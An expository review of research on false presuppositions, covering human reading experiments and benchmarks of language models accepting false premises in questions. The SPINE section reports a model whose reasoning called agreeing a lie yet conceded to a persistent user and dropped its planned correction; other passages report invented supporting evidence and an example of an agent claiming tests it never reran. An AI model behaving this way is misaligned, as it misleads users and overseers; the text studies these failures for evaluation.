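All these participants heard or read single sentences, which some compared with a picture or film. A person reading an article has to compare it with what she already knows. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) tested this with statements that most students could recognise as false. In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates listened to a mixture of true and false sentences. One sentence about the harm heavy drinking does to the liver included the false clause "which is an organ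 found only in humans". The students caught an average of 16.0 out of 18 falsehoods in main clauses and 14.6 in the clauses between commas. In the second experiment, students read short paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything false. After a correction for what each student knew, the 33 who read sentences with "which" clauses caught 80% of the falsehoods in main clauses and 69% of those in the "which" clauses. Another 30 students read versions in which "and" joined two main clauses, and the position of the falsehood made almost no difference (78% and 79%).

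These "which" clauses are side remarks, which an annotator should record as assertions, so the experiment doesn't measure presupposition. It does show that readers scrutinise the background of a sentence less than its main point, even when they are looking for errors and can reread. On a later memory test, they recognised false facts from the background and the main point about equally well, so they had taken in the background facts but not questioned them.

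Baker and Wagner also describe an earlier experiment by Baker that is closer to a presupposed error in ordinary prose. College students read a passage in which one sentence began "As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan" and then described how he entertained legislators at home. When asked to underline whatever was hard to understand, only 24% noticed anything wrong. When Baker warned readers that some passages contradicted what they knew, 51% noticed. Most of the students said afterwards that they were well aware that Reagan had been governor of California.

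Presupposing something can also make an error easier to catch. In 1982 Glenberg and colleagues wrote passages in which one sentence contradicted the one before it, for instance by calling political opinion stable just after describing how much it fluctuated. Readers reported the contradiction more often when the later sentence referred back with "this stability" than when it introduced the stability as something new. The researchers attributed the difference to readers looking back for what "this" referred to and finding the conflict. This suggests that readers are more likely to notice a false presupposition when it contradicts the previous sentence than when it contradicts only their general knowledge. The false presupposition that Curie won a third prize is the harder kind to notice, because nothing else in the passage conflicts with it.

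### The cat in the bathroom

Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) adapted Loftus's design and matched the presupposing and asserting versions more closely. They recruited 90 Italian master's and doctoral students with no background in linguistics and analysed the answers of 86. The students watched a cartoon, just under two and a half minutes long, in which a cat makes trouble in the bathroom while its owner showers. They then listened to 20 recorded sentences and marked each one "true", "false" or "I don't know".

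The experiment turned on six of these sentences, each with a false detail that a student heard in one of three forms. One detail was the presence of combs, which do not appear in the cartoon. In translation, with capitals for the main stress, the versions were:

- The CAT did not like the combs.
- The cat did not like the COMBS.
- There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM.

The first two presuppose the combs, once in the background and once in focus, and the last asserts them. Three of the false details came in phrases like "the combs" and three in temporal clauses, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", which it never does. A week later, without seeing the cartoon again, the students heard all six details again, this time as assertions such as "There were combs". Students who had first heard an assertion therefore heard the same key words twice, as in Loftus's experiment. For each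 false sentence, students gained 1 point for answering "false", got 0 for "I don't know", and lost 1 point for "true".

The table shows how much lower presupposed details scored, on average, than asserted ones. The same-day figures for temporal clauses are sums of the coefficients that Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues report.

| How students first heard the detail | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
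| "The" phrase, in the background | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| "The" phrase, in focus | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Temporal clause, in the background | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Temporal clause, in focus | −0.26 | −0.22 |

A drop of 0.33 is equivalent to one student in three answering "I don't know" instead of "false", or one in six answering "true" instead of "false". Both same-day differences for "the" phrases are statistically reliable, and there was no reliable sign that temporal clauses behaved differently. So presupposing a false detail made it harder to catch, and stressing the detail didn't help. This is some evidence against the view that focus turns a presupposition into something like an assertion.

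The results after a week are weaker. The two differences for temporal clauses are reliable (p = .02 and .04), but the one for background "the" phrases is only a trend (p = .09), although the article's discussion presents it as an established effect. After a week, the average score for "the" details that students had first heard in the background was −0.31, meaning that more students accepted the combs than rejected them. The corresponding score for asserted details works out at about −0.14, so more students accepted these than rejected them too. Every student in the experiment heard about the combs in the first week, so the design can't separate a false memory created by the sentence from ordinary forgetting of whether the cat chewed combs or toothbrushes. *The weight of words*, a conference poster discussed below, cites 2024 research by Miller as a sign that presupposing and asserting may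 not differ at all in their effects on memory.

The comb sentences are also harder to interpret because they contain a "not". On Russell's wider reading of the negation, "The cat did not like the combs" is true if there were no combs. A student who noticed the error and reasoned this way would have marked the sentence "true" and lost a point, while one who shared Strawson's intuition might have marked it "I don't know". The asserted version doesn't have this problem, since "there were combs" is plainly false. Some of the same-day difference may therefore reflect how people label a failed presupposition rather than whether they notice it. The temporal example has no "not", so the problem doesn't affect every item.

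*Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task with 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. All three groups accepted false statements as true more often when the sentence presupposed the false part. Background presuppositions misled the 10-year-olds, and possibly the 7-year-olds, more than the adults. This gives teachers some reason to worry about background falsehoods when they let children look things up with a chatbot, but the study used spoken sentences about videos, not written explanations.

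### Which question the sentence answers

A presupposition is usually separate from the main point, so a listener might miss a false one either because the wording marks the information as already settled or because the information has nothing to do with what the listener wants to know. Linguists call information "at issue" if it bears on the question that the people talking are trying to answer.

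Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi (2025), in *Are presuppositions really misleading?*, separately varied whether a speaker presupposed or asserted false information and whether that information was at issue. Participants judged false statements from either a suspect, whom they had reason to distrust, or a more reliable witness. They detected the false information faster and more accurately when it was at issue. They also identified false assertions faster than false presuppositions, so wording had its own effect on speed.

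A preregistered follow-up, *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026), had 400 participants, half of them reading in a second language. They read a short crime report and then a dialogue in which an informant answered a policeman's question, and judged whether the answer was true. In six of the twelve dialogues, the informant said something false. The experimenters varied whether the policeman's question asked about the false part or left it in the background. Accuracy dropped sharply when the false part was in the background, and the people who caught it took longer.

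Second-language readers were slower than native speakers but slightly more accurate. The weakest, who scored below 70 out of 100 on a vocabulary test, showed no clear difference between falsehoods that were at issue and those in the background, perhaps because they had to work through every part of the sentence. The breakdown by language ability was not part of the planned analysis and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

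These results seem to conflict with the cat experiment, where putting the false detail in focus made no difference on the day. But the police dialogues gave a stronger cue by including an explicit question, while the Italian students had to work out what each sentence was about from the speaker's stress alone. Listeners may need more than stress to start checking a detail.

A chatbot user usually asks a question, and the question determines what is at issue. If a student asks where Curie worked and the answer is that she directed a laboratory in Paris after winning her third Nobel Prize, the student has no particular reason to check the number of prizes. The student would have paid attention to that number if the question had been how many prizes Curie won. An evaluator who has both the question and the answer can therefore roughly guess which errors the user is likely to miss, including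 errors in background assertions as well as in presuppositions.

### Persuasion

Readers often have no way to notice an error, so whether they notice is only part of what matters. Three experiments published in 2023 tested whether German readers find a message more persuasive when it presupposes a claim than when it asserts the claim. Each item was a pair of sentences. The first either supported the presupposition of the second or was neutral, and the second came with or without a presupposition trigger. Readers rated how persuasive the message was on four scales from 1 to 7, including how trustworthy it was and how much it motivated them to buy the product.

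The triggers were *auch* ("too") in advertisements for environmentally friendly products, *wieder* ("again") in advertisements for medicines, and factive verbs in politicians' statements about equal opportunities. In the medicine advertisements, the first sentence said that brittle hair and nails were either often or seldom a sign of iron deficiency, depending on the version. The next sentence said that the product made up the deficiency, with or without the word "again". The table gives the advantage of the version with the trigger, in points on the 7-point scale.

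| Trigger | Readers | After a neutral sentence | After a supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too" | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| "Again" | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Factive verbs | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 |

All three advantages after neutral sentences were statistically reliable. After supporting sentences, neither "too" nor factive verbs made a reliable difference, and "again" made the advertisement less persuasive. So the presupposition helped only when readers had to accommodate it. The researchers expected the advantage to be bigger for readers who cared more about the topic, such as those most concerned about their health, but found no consistent sign of this.

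The versions being compared differed in more than what they presupposed. In the environmental advertisements, the version with "too" also addressed the reader directly ("you too"). Direct address may persuade people on its own, but then it should also have done so after supporting sentences. The factive verbs may have had another effect as well, since a politician who "knows" something sounds better informed than one who "claims" it. Most importantly, readers rated how persuasive a message seemed, and nobody tested whether they came to believe what it presupposed. The advantages are also small, at most about half a point out of seven.

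The experiment with factive verbs also measured eye movements, which bear on why readers accept presuppositions. Lombardi Vallauri (2021) argues in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* that people resist when they notice somebody trying to change their beliefs. An assertion makes the attempt obvious, whereas a presupposition presents its content as something the listener already agrees with, so the listener processes it less deeply. He notes that persuasive writers use this effect. In a collection of eight kinds of text, implicit wording with questionable content made up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lessons, though his count includes hints and vague expressions as well as presuppositions.

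Measurements suggest that readers spend more effort on new presuppositions, though they should spend less if they process presuppositions less deeply. The German readers took an average of 3.8 seconds to read a sentence with a factive verb when its presupposition was new, and 2.6 seconds when the opening sentence had already supported it. Lombardi Vallauri himself reviews brain recordings in which new presuppositions took more effort than new assertions. He suggests that the effort goes into fitting the new information in, which leaves less for asking whether it is true. Listeners have no time to go back, so whatever they fail to check at once goes unchecked. This is plausible for speech but can't fully explain what happens with text, because Baker and Wagner's students could reread as often as they liked and still missed background falsehoods.

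### Credibility

In *The weight of words*, Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025) measured belief more directly. Two hundred people read five short stories, each containing two target claims, then rated statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". One story was about the Nazca lines, the huge drawings in the Peruvian desert. Some participants read the assertion "The Nazca lines served as a solar calendar". Others read a sentence that presupposed this claim, such as one about how many people were "still not aware that the Nazca Lines served as a solar calendar". Everyone then rated the statement that the lines were used as a kind of calendar.

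The table gives the difference in credibility between each kind of presupposition and an assertion. The Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, so a value below 1 counts against a difference.

| Trigger | Difference from assertion | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factive verb or adjective | +1.4 | −4.5 to +7.3 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual | −0.8 | −6.6 to +5.0 | 0.31 |
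| Change-of-state verb | −6.0 | −11.8 to −0.1 | 2.3 |
| "Again" and similar words | −12.3 | −18.1 to −6.5 | 696 |

Readers found a claim about as credible when a factive or a counterfactual presupposed it as when a sentence asserted it, though a Bayes factor of a third is only modest evidence of no difference. Change-of-state verbs may have lowered credibility a little, and "again" and similar words clearly lowered it. No trigger reliably made a claim more credible than asserting it did. Readers who knew something about the topic were less likely to accept the false information, whether a sentence asserted or presupposed it.

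The low score for "again" needs careful interpretation because the sample sentences on the poster are negated. One is "the Nazca lines did not serve as a solar calendar anymore". In another, the Paracas people, who made the lines, did not try to predict eclipses with them "again" after several failures. If a reader misses "anymore" or "again", the sentence appears to deny the claim. The factive sentence also contains a "not", but it applies to people's awareness and leaves the words "the Nazca Lines served as a solar calendar" intact. The sentences therefore differ in both the trigger and the position of the negation. In a follow-up with 204 people, Peters, Çapar and colleagues varied the construction around the trigger and found that the construction and the trigger jointly affected credibility. It would be premature to tell evaluators that "again" is harmless in a sentence without negation,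 such as "Argentina won the World Cup again in 1978".

This result for "again" doesn't contradict the German one. Readers can find an advertisement more persuasive as a whole while remaining unsure about the claim it presupposes. Also, the sentences with "again" in the German advertisements didn't contain "not".

The cat experiment and the Nazca stories differ in what people knew. The Italian students had just watched the cartoon, so they could have noticed that the detail about the combs was false, but presupposing it made them less likely to. Most people who read about the Nazca lines would have had nothing to check the claim against, and they believed it about as readily when it was the object of a factive verb as when the text asserted it. The experiments suggest that presupposing a falsehood does more harm than asserting it by making readers less alert to mistakes they could have caught.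 For readers who couldn't have caught the mistake, the two seem roughly equally bad.

Evaluators therefore have no good reason to weight presupposed errors less than asserted ones by default. Weighting them more makes sense mainly when a text's safety depends on knowledgeable readers noticing mistakes, as when a doctor reviews a drafted summary. Even then, nobody has measured the difference well enough to set a specific weight.

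### Who gets the blame

Theorists disagree about whether speakers are less responsible for what they presuppose than for what they assert. If they are, an evaluator might give presupposed errors less weight. Yablo holds that speakers vouch for what they assert but generally not for what they presuppose, and some linguists take a similar view. Oswald Ducrot, for example, held that a presupposition echoes a "collective voice", so the speaker takes no direct responsibility for it. Others argue the opposite, because a speaker who treats something as beyond dispute seems more committed to it.

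In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) tested what a speaker loses when a claim turns out to be false. In one story, the participant is a supervisor who wants to know why the projector isn't in the conference room. Two colleagues reply by email, and each conveys that Louis took it. Depending on the condition, a colleague asserts this ("The projector is not here. Louis removed it"), presupposes that somebody removed it ("It was Louis who removed the projector") or merely suggests that Louis did ("Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday"). The projector turns out to have only been misplaced. The participant then has to choose which colleague to give a demeaning task and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

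In one experiment, 43 participants chose between a colleague who had asserted a falsehood and one who had presupposed it. They split almost evenly over whom to punish, and 58% asked the presupposing colleague for advice, which is not reliably different from half. A larger experiment with 151 participants added presuppositions triggered by "the", "after", "only" and counterfactuals, and participants split 50–50 on both questions. A sample of that size could miss a preference of up to about eight percentage points either way, but not a large one.

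"Again" was a possible exception in the larger experiment. There, 16 of 21 people chose to punish the colleague who had asserted the falsehood rather than the one who had presupposed it with "again", but that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of triggers tested. Mazzarella and colleagues then ran another experiment with 74 people on "again", "also", "too" and "even", triggers that leave the rest of the sentence easy to judge as true or false, and found no reliable difference there either.

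Merely suggesting the falsehood did protect the speaker's reputation. When choosing whom to ask for advice, 77% of 39 people chose a colleague who had suggested it over one who had presupposed it. When the alternative was a colleague who had asserted it, 73% of 41 people chose the one who had suggested it, as did 70% of 50 people in a repeat of that comparison. Choices about whom to punish showed no reliable difference in any of these comparisons, although 63% of the 41 people punished the colleague who had asserted the falsehood. These figures exclude the many participants who did not think the colleague meant to suggest that the projector had gone, but the advantage in trust remains when they are included. Hall and Mazzarella reported the same ranking in 2023, with speakers held about equally accountable for assertions and presuppositions and less accountable for implicatures.

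People in these stories were deciding whom to trust after a falsehood had caused them trouble, and they did not treat presupposing it as an excuse. Yablo's astronomers, who take for granted that numbers exist, may still be right not to feel answerable for it, because nothing in their audience's lives depends on it. A false presupposition that someone won a third Nobel Prize is more like the missing projector, since a reader may repeat it and be wrong. People hold speakers less responsible for misleading implicatures than for presupposed errors, which also supports listing the two separately.

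The participants in these experiments listened to recordings, read advertisements and short stories, or imagined emails from colleagues. None of them was judging text they believed a language model had written, so readers may not accommodate a chatbot's presuppositions to the same degree. Stalnaker's explanation depends on Bob trusting Alice to know about her own family. A reader may trust a chatbot more than that on the history of science, or much less after catching it in a mistake. Readers may not blame a chatbot in the same way either, because they can't give it a demeaning task, and can stop asking it for advice only by finding the answers somewhere else.

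## False presuppositions taken over from the user's question

Users' questions often contain false presuppositions, and a language model that answers such a question without correcting the premise presupposes the same falsehood. Researchers have measured this source of false presuppositions better than any other, because they can choose the false premise in advance and check the reply for it.

Suppose a user asks, "What did Marie Curie do after she won her third Nobel Prize?" These three replies are inventions.

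| What the reply does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Corrects the premise | Curie won two Nobel Prizes, not three. After the second, she directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris. |
| Asserts the premise | Curie won three Nobel Prizes. She went on to direct a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris. |
| Only presupposes it | After her third Nobel Prize, Curie directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris. |

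The second and third replies convey the same falsehood, but only the second gives it a sentence of its own.

A model could also reply only "She directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris." That sentence is true and, on its own, presupposes nothing false. As an answer to this question, it still suggests that she won a third prize, because the user will expect anyone who knew otherwise to say so. A checker therefore needs to see the question as well as the reply to find the problem.

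### Raising the strength of the presupposition

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how much models' answers depend on how firmly the user seems to believe a false claim. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. They put each claim into five queries, ranging from a neutral question (level 0) to a demand for a document supporting the claim (level 4). One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, when it lies to the west.

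The table gives accuracy on false claims only, measured as the share of replies that disagreed with the claim. All three models had reasoning switched on, so they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used medium reasoning effort.

| Level | What the user does | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 78.8% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
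| 1 | Mentions having learned that it is, and asks for more | 68.7% | 71.1% | 79.2% |
| 2 | Calls it widely accepted, and asks for further evidence | 63.4% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| 3 | Cites credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 50.2% | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| 4 | Demands a report confirming it | 29.6% | 63.3% | 58.8% |

GPT-OSS 20B has the largest drop in accuracy on false claims when they are worded more firmly, from 78.8% to 29.6%. Its accuracy over all claims drops less, from 70.6% to 54.5%, because its accuracy on true claims rises from 63.8% to 81.2%. Firmer wording makes the model agree more often whether or not the claim is true.

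The fall to 29.6% overstates what happens with ordinary questions. At levels 3 and 4, the user asks for writing that supports the claim, so a model that complies may be following an instruction rather than taking the premise for granted. Up to level 2, the user only wants information, and GPT-OSS 20B loses 15 of the 49 points there. Some of the wordings also aren't presuppositions in the linguist's sense. "It is widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" puts the claim forward openly, without a factive verb or any other presupposition trigger. Not all of the other 70.4% of replies at level 4 agreed with the false claim, since neutral replies also count as inaccurate.

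Sathyanathan and colleagues also ran each model with reasoning off or at its minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. On false claims, the gain ranged from under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13 for GPT-OSS 20B. The models with reasoning still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five levels. At level 3, reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on false claims from 73.6% to 68.1%.

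Of 240 examined replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, 57% had written reasoning that expressed doubt. In 43%, the model had picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always at levels 3 and 4. Reasoning also made neutral replies rarer, so a wrong answer was more likely to be a confident one.

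The five levels come from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023), which tested an earlier generation of models on 1,945 health claims. Between the neutral question and the writing demand, agreement with false claims rose from 26% to 62% for ChatGPT and from 28% to 60% for GPT-4. Bing Copilot, which searched the web before answering, rose only from 23% to 28%. But the paper also tested invented claims that were unlikely to appear in any training data, such as that a liquid-only diet helps people manage depression, and Copilot supported 71% of these at the highest level. Search may have helped mainly where someone had already published a rebuttal.

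### Triggers, plausibility and knowledge

Two German experiments stayed closer to the linguistic notion of presupposition. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 yes–no questions, each presupposing that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The questions varied in the word or construction that triggered the presupposition (23 triggers of seven types), whether they were plain or contained "not" or "possibly", how likely the activity was, and which parties were involved. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered each question three times.

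The likelihood of the presupposed activity had the clearest effect. GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 18.1% of replies when the activity was normal for a politician at a conference, such as giving a speech, and in 1.9% when it was something like karaoke. Llama rejected only 11.4% of the likely presuppositions and 19.7% of the unlikely ones.

Llama rejected presuppositions less often when they were embedded in questions with "not" (16.3%) or "possibly" (9.4%) than when they appeared in plain questions (20.5%). GPT-4o rejected between 83% and 85% in all three types of question.

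The type of trigger had no reliable effect on whether either model accepted a presupposition once the analysis controlled for the other factors. Before that adjustment, GPT-4o most often accepted presuppositions triggered by factive verbs (13.8%), and Llama most often accepted those triggered by words like "again" (67.4%). Based on these results, evaluators have no reason to concentrate on one kind of trigger.

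*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) reports the companion experiment, which tested the same models on party policy. Its 882 loaded questions used factive verbs, for example asking whether voters had noticed that the CDU/CSU was against Ukraine joining the EU, when in fact the CDU/CSU supported it. The table compares the two experiments. The remaining replies were too vague to classify.

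| Model | Conference questions: accepted / rejected | Policy questions: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% / 84.1% | 41.4% / 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% / 15.6% | 31.3% / 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.5% / 2.4% | 64.1% / 10.4% |

GPT-4o did much worse on the policy questions. The factive verbs can't explain this, because GPT-4o rejected 82% of the presuppositions they triggered in the conference questions. More likely, it did worse because a party could easily hold the policy in question, whereas its leader would seldom speak at a rival party's conference.

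Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models accept false presuppositions. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly about each policy, three times with "yes" as the right answer and three times with "no". When GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the false presupposition in all three of its replies for only 53% of the loaded questions. It also answered the direct questions correctly more often when the right answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%). The researchers compare this to the way people avoid disagreeing so as not to embarrass each other, but a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same figures.

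Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, found a similar gap between models' ability to identify false claims and how often they correct them. Their benchmark, ECHOMIST, includes 2,085 queries that presuppose a circulating, potentially harmful false claim. The queries came from real chatbot conversations, social media and rewriting by GPT-4. The researchers scored 15 models' replies from 1 (reinforces or ignores the falsehood) to 5 (fully corrects it). Llama 3.1 70B scored 1 on 57% of these queries, GPT-4 on 37.3% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, on 25.8%. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about whether such claims were true. When the falsehood dated from 2025, after the training data of most models ended, most models scored 1 on more than 70% of queries.

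Guo and colleagues also put the same false claims into five kinds of query. Models did best when the user asked outright whether the claim was true, and worst when the user asked a question that assumed it was true, such as how far from a 5G tower one has to live to avoid the radiation. About 60% of replies to this last kind of query passed on the misinformation.

Models do better when the user asks about the claim itself. It is less clear that they miss presupposed claims more often than stated ones, because the two categories aren't cleanly separated. The example of a "stated" premise asks why the American deep state killed John F. Kennedy, which presupposes that it did.

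### Questions that people really ask

Researchers or models wrote most of the queries described so far. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) instead used about 8,400 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. One user asked how power plants store current, although they don't store it. Annotators relied on the most upvoted comment to decide what was false.

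CREPE's presuppositions include assumptions that no particular word triggers. When someone asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, for example, the annotators record the assumption that the block is strong. The question would have little point without that assumption.

CREPE mainly tested whether a system could detect the false presupposition, not how it would reply. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best system without access to the Reddit comments scored 67.1. People who could search the web scored 70.9, and people who could read the top comment scored 85.1. So even people find many of these presuppositions hard to judge. Yu and colleagues looked at only a handful of replies, from a version of GPT-3, and found that most contained false information and few identified the false presupposition.

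Chatbot users may ask such questions less often than people on that forum. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found false presuppositions in about 13% of a sample of 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Guo and colleagues estimated that only one WildChat conversation in 500 involved misinformation, but they were looking for widely shared, harmful claims, and most mistaken premises are more mundane.

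### Models from 2026

The most recent test of large commercial models gives much better results, at least for the first reply. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) put 100 CREPE questions to four of these models. A second language model then played a user who was sure of the false premise and kept arguing for it until the tested model asserted it without qualification or the conversation reached 25 turns.

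| Model | First reply doesn't state the correct position | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |

The last two columns include the failures in the first. In one conversation, the simulated user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, but on the twelfth turn it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the first column is the better guide to ordinary use, while the others show how easily models abandon a correction when the user keeps arguing.

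The results in the first column may look better than they should for two reasons. CREPE has been public since 2022, so its questions and the Reddit answers to them may be in the models' training data. Tang and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 86% of a sample of false-presupposition turns, but that check covered only whether the model had given in.

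Smaller models still often accept false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues tested four open models of around 8 billion parameters, along with Gemini 3 Flash, and found that models given a question without special instructions rarely rejected its false presupposition. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model already in use on people's devices answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions as if the premise were true, 56 percentage points more than a comparable Llama model. It needlessly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so its behavior didn't simply reflect a general trade-off between caution and helpfulness.

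Answers that accept a false presupposition don't sound any less sure than others. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether five models' confidence in their answers could separate 500 CREPE questions with false presuppositions from 500 without. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When the models were asked directly about the premise, four scored 0.64 to 0.67, which is better but still weak, and the fifth scored 0.43.

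A low rate of accepting false presuppositions is no use if the model also rejects true ones. Wang and colleagues found that methods that made models better at rejecting false presuppositions usually made them worse on ordinary questions. Evaluations should therefore include questions whose presuppositions are true.

### How the replies were coded

None of these figures gives the share of replies that only presuppose the falsehood. The table shows where each coding scheme would probably put the third Curie reply, "After her third Nobel Prize, Curie directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris." One scheme comes from the SYCON benchmark. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces SYCON's instructions to the judge.

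| Source | Possible labels | Likely label for the Curie reply | What else gets that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sathyanathan and colleagues; Kaur and colleagues | Agree, disagree, neutral | Agree | Explicit agreement |
| Sieker and colleagues; Lachenmaier and colleagues | Accommodated, rejected, imprecise | Accommodated | Explicit agreement |
| Guo and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 1 | Explicit agreement, and replies that ignore the premise |
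| *Authority Bias in Language Models* | 1 or 0 | 0 | Explicit agreement |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* | Abstains or confabulates | Confabulates | Explicit agreement |
| Tang and colleagues | 0 to 4, plus whether the correction appears | 1, with no correction | Other replies that mostly side with the user without asserting the premise |

The German annotators were the most careful about silent acceptance. Their guidelines count a bare "Ja" as accommodation, because answering a loaded question accepts its premise. They also count a reply saying it was unclear how many voters "know about this point", because "know" is a factive verb. But they give the same label to a reply that states the falsehood outright.

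Only the scale in Tang and colleagues separates replies that assert the premise (scored 0) from replies that side with the user without asserting it (scored 1). The 2% to 8% of first replies without a correction could still include both kinds, as well as replies that missed the point.

Replies that correct a false presupposition without mentioning it also need a label. Suppose a user's question assumes that Curie won a third Nobel Prize, and the model answers, "After her second Nobel Prize, Curie directed a laboratory in Paris." Lachenmaier and colleagues would count this as a rejection, because their guidelines accept a reply that gives the correct information without pointing out the error. A user who reads quickly may miss the correction and still believe that Curie won three prizes.

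The German researchers have released their data, so someone could relabel the replies without running new models. I would use five labels: openly corrects the premise, silently corrects it, asserts it, only presupposes it, and avoids it. Annotators would have to see the question as well as the reply, or they would miss bare answers such as "Ja".

### The limits of planted falsehoods

All these tests begin with a falsehood supplied by the user, so they measure how often a model accepts it. Their scores can't stand in for how often a model introduces false presuppositions of its own in free text. A model may accept a question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize out of deference to the user, yet never mention a third prize when asked for a short biography of her. Another might correct every user and still get the number of prizes wrong in its own writing.

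The judges also check for only one falsehood, which the researchers identified in advance. A reply that corrects the number of prizes and then says that Curie "did not regret moving to the United States" would pass, although she never moved there. Anyone checking ordinary output must first find the presuppositions.

The 2026 figures give a very rough estimate of how often models take over a false presupposition from a question. If 13% of questions contain one and a model fails to correct 2% to 8% of those, the problem affects about 0.3% to 1% of first answers. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because the two figures come from different sets of questions and some of the failures will be assertions or evasions rather than presuppositions. It also excludes false presuppositions in answers to questions that contained none.

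## False presuppositions the model introduces itself

A language model can also presuppose something false that nobody suggested to it. It may rely on outdated knowledge, refer to a paper or court case that doesn't exist, or report work it didn't do. The invented sentences in the table show how a model can presuppose each kind of false claim rather than assert it.

| Mistake | Sentence | False presupposition |
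|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, grew up in York County. | Wolf is governor. (He left office in January 2023.) |
| Invented court case | The ruling in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* helped passengers. | There was such a ruling. |
| Unperformed work | After rerunning the tests, I merged the change. | The agent reran the tests. |

Researchers have documented all three mistakes, but mostly in replies that assert the falsehood, often because the prompt asked about it directly. Models probably presuppose the same falsehoods when the prompt asks about something else, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

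### Outdated knowledge

Models learn most of their facts from text that predates a cutoff, and some of those facts later change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him. It also named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left at the end of 2020, so a model can be out of date even about changes before its cutoff.

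These answers are assertions because the questions asked for a name. If a user asks how Pennsylvania funds its schools, a model with the same outdated knowledge could write "Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, has proposed...", and the user would have less reason to check the name.

Checking how confident the model is doesn't help much to find outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues tried several existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness, and none separated facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. The methods scored 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier they trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where only a fifth of the answers could be sent for an outside check, the classifier picked out 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. But the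 classifier works on the first word of a short answer, so it would need testing on names inside longer texts.

Verb tense can also be out of date. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In [year] there" and looked at which verb came next. They took a model's implicit current year to be the first year y for which

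p(past tense | y) < p(present or future tense | y).

In 13 models without chat training, this year was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data.

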